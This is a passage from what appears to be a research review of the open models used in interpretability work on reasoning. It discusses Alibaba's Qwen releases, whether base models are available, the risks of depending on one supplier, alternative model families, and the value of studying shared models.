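| Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | no open weights at all |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, December 2026 | unconfirmed |

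Qwen's release log lists eight Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters. Alibaba has published base versions of at least four of them (0.8B, 2B, 9B and 35B-A3B). It may have withheld the 27B base model, which would explain why Qwen-Scope used a tuned version at that size but base versions of all its other models.

Qwen3.6 is the clearest recent example of a release without base models. In July 2026, Qwen's official collection had four entries, the finished 27B and 35B-A3B models and a compressed version of each. A user had opened a discussion titled "Base model release" on Qwen's page for the 27B model.

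The evidence is less complete for the newest models. Qwen describes the Qwen3.8-27B files as those of a post-trained model, which doesn't rule out a separate base release. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba published that model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence but does not mention a base version. The exception is Qwen4-Max, whose weights Alibaba did not release in any form, according to Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026).

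Alibaba may have little commercial reason to publish base models. In March 2026, Qwen's collection page for Qwen3-Coder-Next showed about 185,000 downloads for the finished model and 1,480 for the base model, less than 1% as many. Download counts understate the importance of research use, but a company deciding what to support would probably notice the difference.

The lack of base models mainly limits experiments that compare a model before and after training. Resampling, probing and steering within one model don't require them. Even the base models that are available are imperfect baselines, since Qwen3.5's already write "wait".

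### Depending on one supplier

Alibaba can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so researchers could study Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 for years, as they did GPT-2 small. They depend on Alibaba for future models, since it decides which sizes to publish, whether to include a base model, and how the network works.

According to TechNode, Qwen4-35B-A3B combines linear and sparse attention to save memory on long texts. Bogdan and colleagues found receiver heads by averaging the weights that each head gives to earlier tokens. Sparse attention skips many of those tokens, and linear attention keeps a running summary of them instead of a separate weight for each. Researchers would therefore have to adapt the method to look for receiver heads in Qwen4, and if they got a different result, they would have difficulty telling whether it came from the model or the new measurement.

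Qwen4-35B-A3B is also larger than its name suggests. Its language model has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion active for each token, but Qwen's Hugging Face page lists 57 billion in total. TechNode mentions additional embeddings for short sequences of tokens, which may account for much of the difference. At 16 bits per parameter, the whole model would occupy about 114 gigabytes, roughly eight times as much as a 7-billion-parameter model. If Alibaba's small models follow the same design, researchers may stay with older Qwen models. That would protect them from sudden changes but make their results less relevant to the models people use.

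Qwen4 lets users switch reasoning off or choose among four levels of effort, which could help researchers compare several amounts of reasoning with the same weights. Qwen3 has only two modes, so it allows a simpler comparison, although a thinking budget can also cut its traces short.

Researchers' choice of models also depends on which tools already exist. Ma and colleagues tested SAE features on Gemma and Llama models, the families that had large public SAE suites before Qwen-Scope. Their only reasoning model was one for which Galichin and colleagues had already published an SAE. Training new SAEs for a less popular model would have taken much more work, though that may not be why they chose these models. As Qwen's tools improve, the incentive to use existing tools will favour Qwen.

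### Alternatives to Qwen

Researchers who want another lineage have several options, each with a drawback. Brand and Lambert listed gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 among the notable open models of 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss reasons at length and has three levels of reasoning effort, but Brand and Lambert judged it weak in general knowledge and in languages other than English. Gemma has some of the best interpretability tools, but the Gemma models in Ma's study were not trained in long reasoning. Olmo 3 produces long reasoning traces and comes with a base model and public training data, but it has far fewer published interpretability tools than Gemma.

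Brand and Lambert recommended Olmo 3 partly because Llama had declined and Alibaba was "withholding some base models". Lambert worked at Ai2 at the time, so he had an interest in promoting Olmo, but the missing Qwen3 base models support his point. The review also warned that doing so many academic experiments on Qwen might make results harder to reproduce on other models.

Smaller open projects give researchers more options. Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, with its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so it could be a modern counterpart to Pythia. NVIDIA has published most of the data for its Nemotron 2 models, but the models combine transformer layers with another kind of network, so researchers would again have to adapt their methods.

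Some researchers already use these alternatives. Nine of the twelve experiments in the table cover more than one lineage, and three of them, all from 2026, include at least one model from outside the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Three selected studies do not establish a trend, but they show that the dependence on Qwen is partly a choice. In two of the three, most of the models are still Qwen descendants.

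### What a shared subject makes possible

Spreading research across as many lineages as possible would also have drawbacks, such as making results harder to compare. Eight of the twelve experiments used the Llama-8B distill of R1, and some of the most useful comparisons in the earlier sections were possible only because they did. For example, Ward's backtracking direction and Venhoff's unsuccessful Llama hybrid came from the same base model. If the groups had used different models, the hybrid's failure could have meant that its base model lacked the direction.

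Studying the same models also makes it easier for researchers to criticise each other's work, as when Ma and colleagues tested Galichin's public SAE. Heavy use also exposes a model's peculiarities. Because so many groups trained Qwen2.5-Math and argued about the results, researchers now know that it memorised benchmark problems, writes Python it can't run and responds strongly to its prompt format. A less popular family may have equally awkward quirks that nobody has found, so switching to it would remove the known problems but might introduce unknown ones.

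By concentrating on one model, researchers can end up with a good explanation of an unusual one. The Llama-8B distill has the most connected results, but it was trained without reinforcement learning, unlike R1 itself, Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3 Think. It may therefore be a poor guide to reasoning models trained partly by reinforcement learning.

Bogdan and colleagues developed their method on a Qwen distill and then repeated the resampling on a Llama distill, which was a reasonable compromise. A second model with a different teacher as well as a different base would have made the test stronger, and Olmo 3 7B is small enough to use for this.
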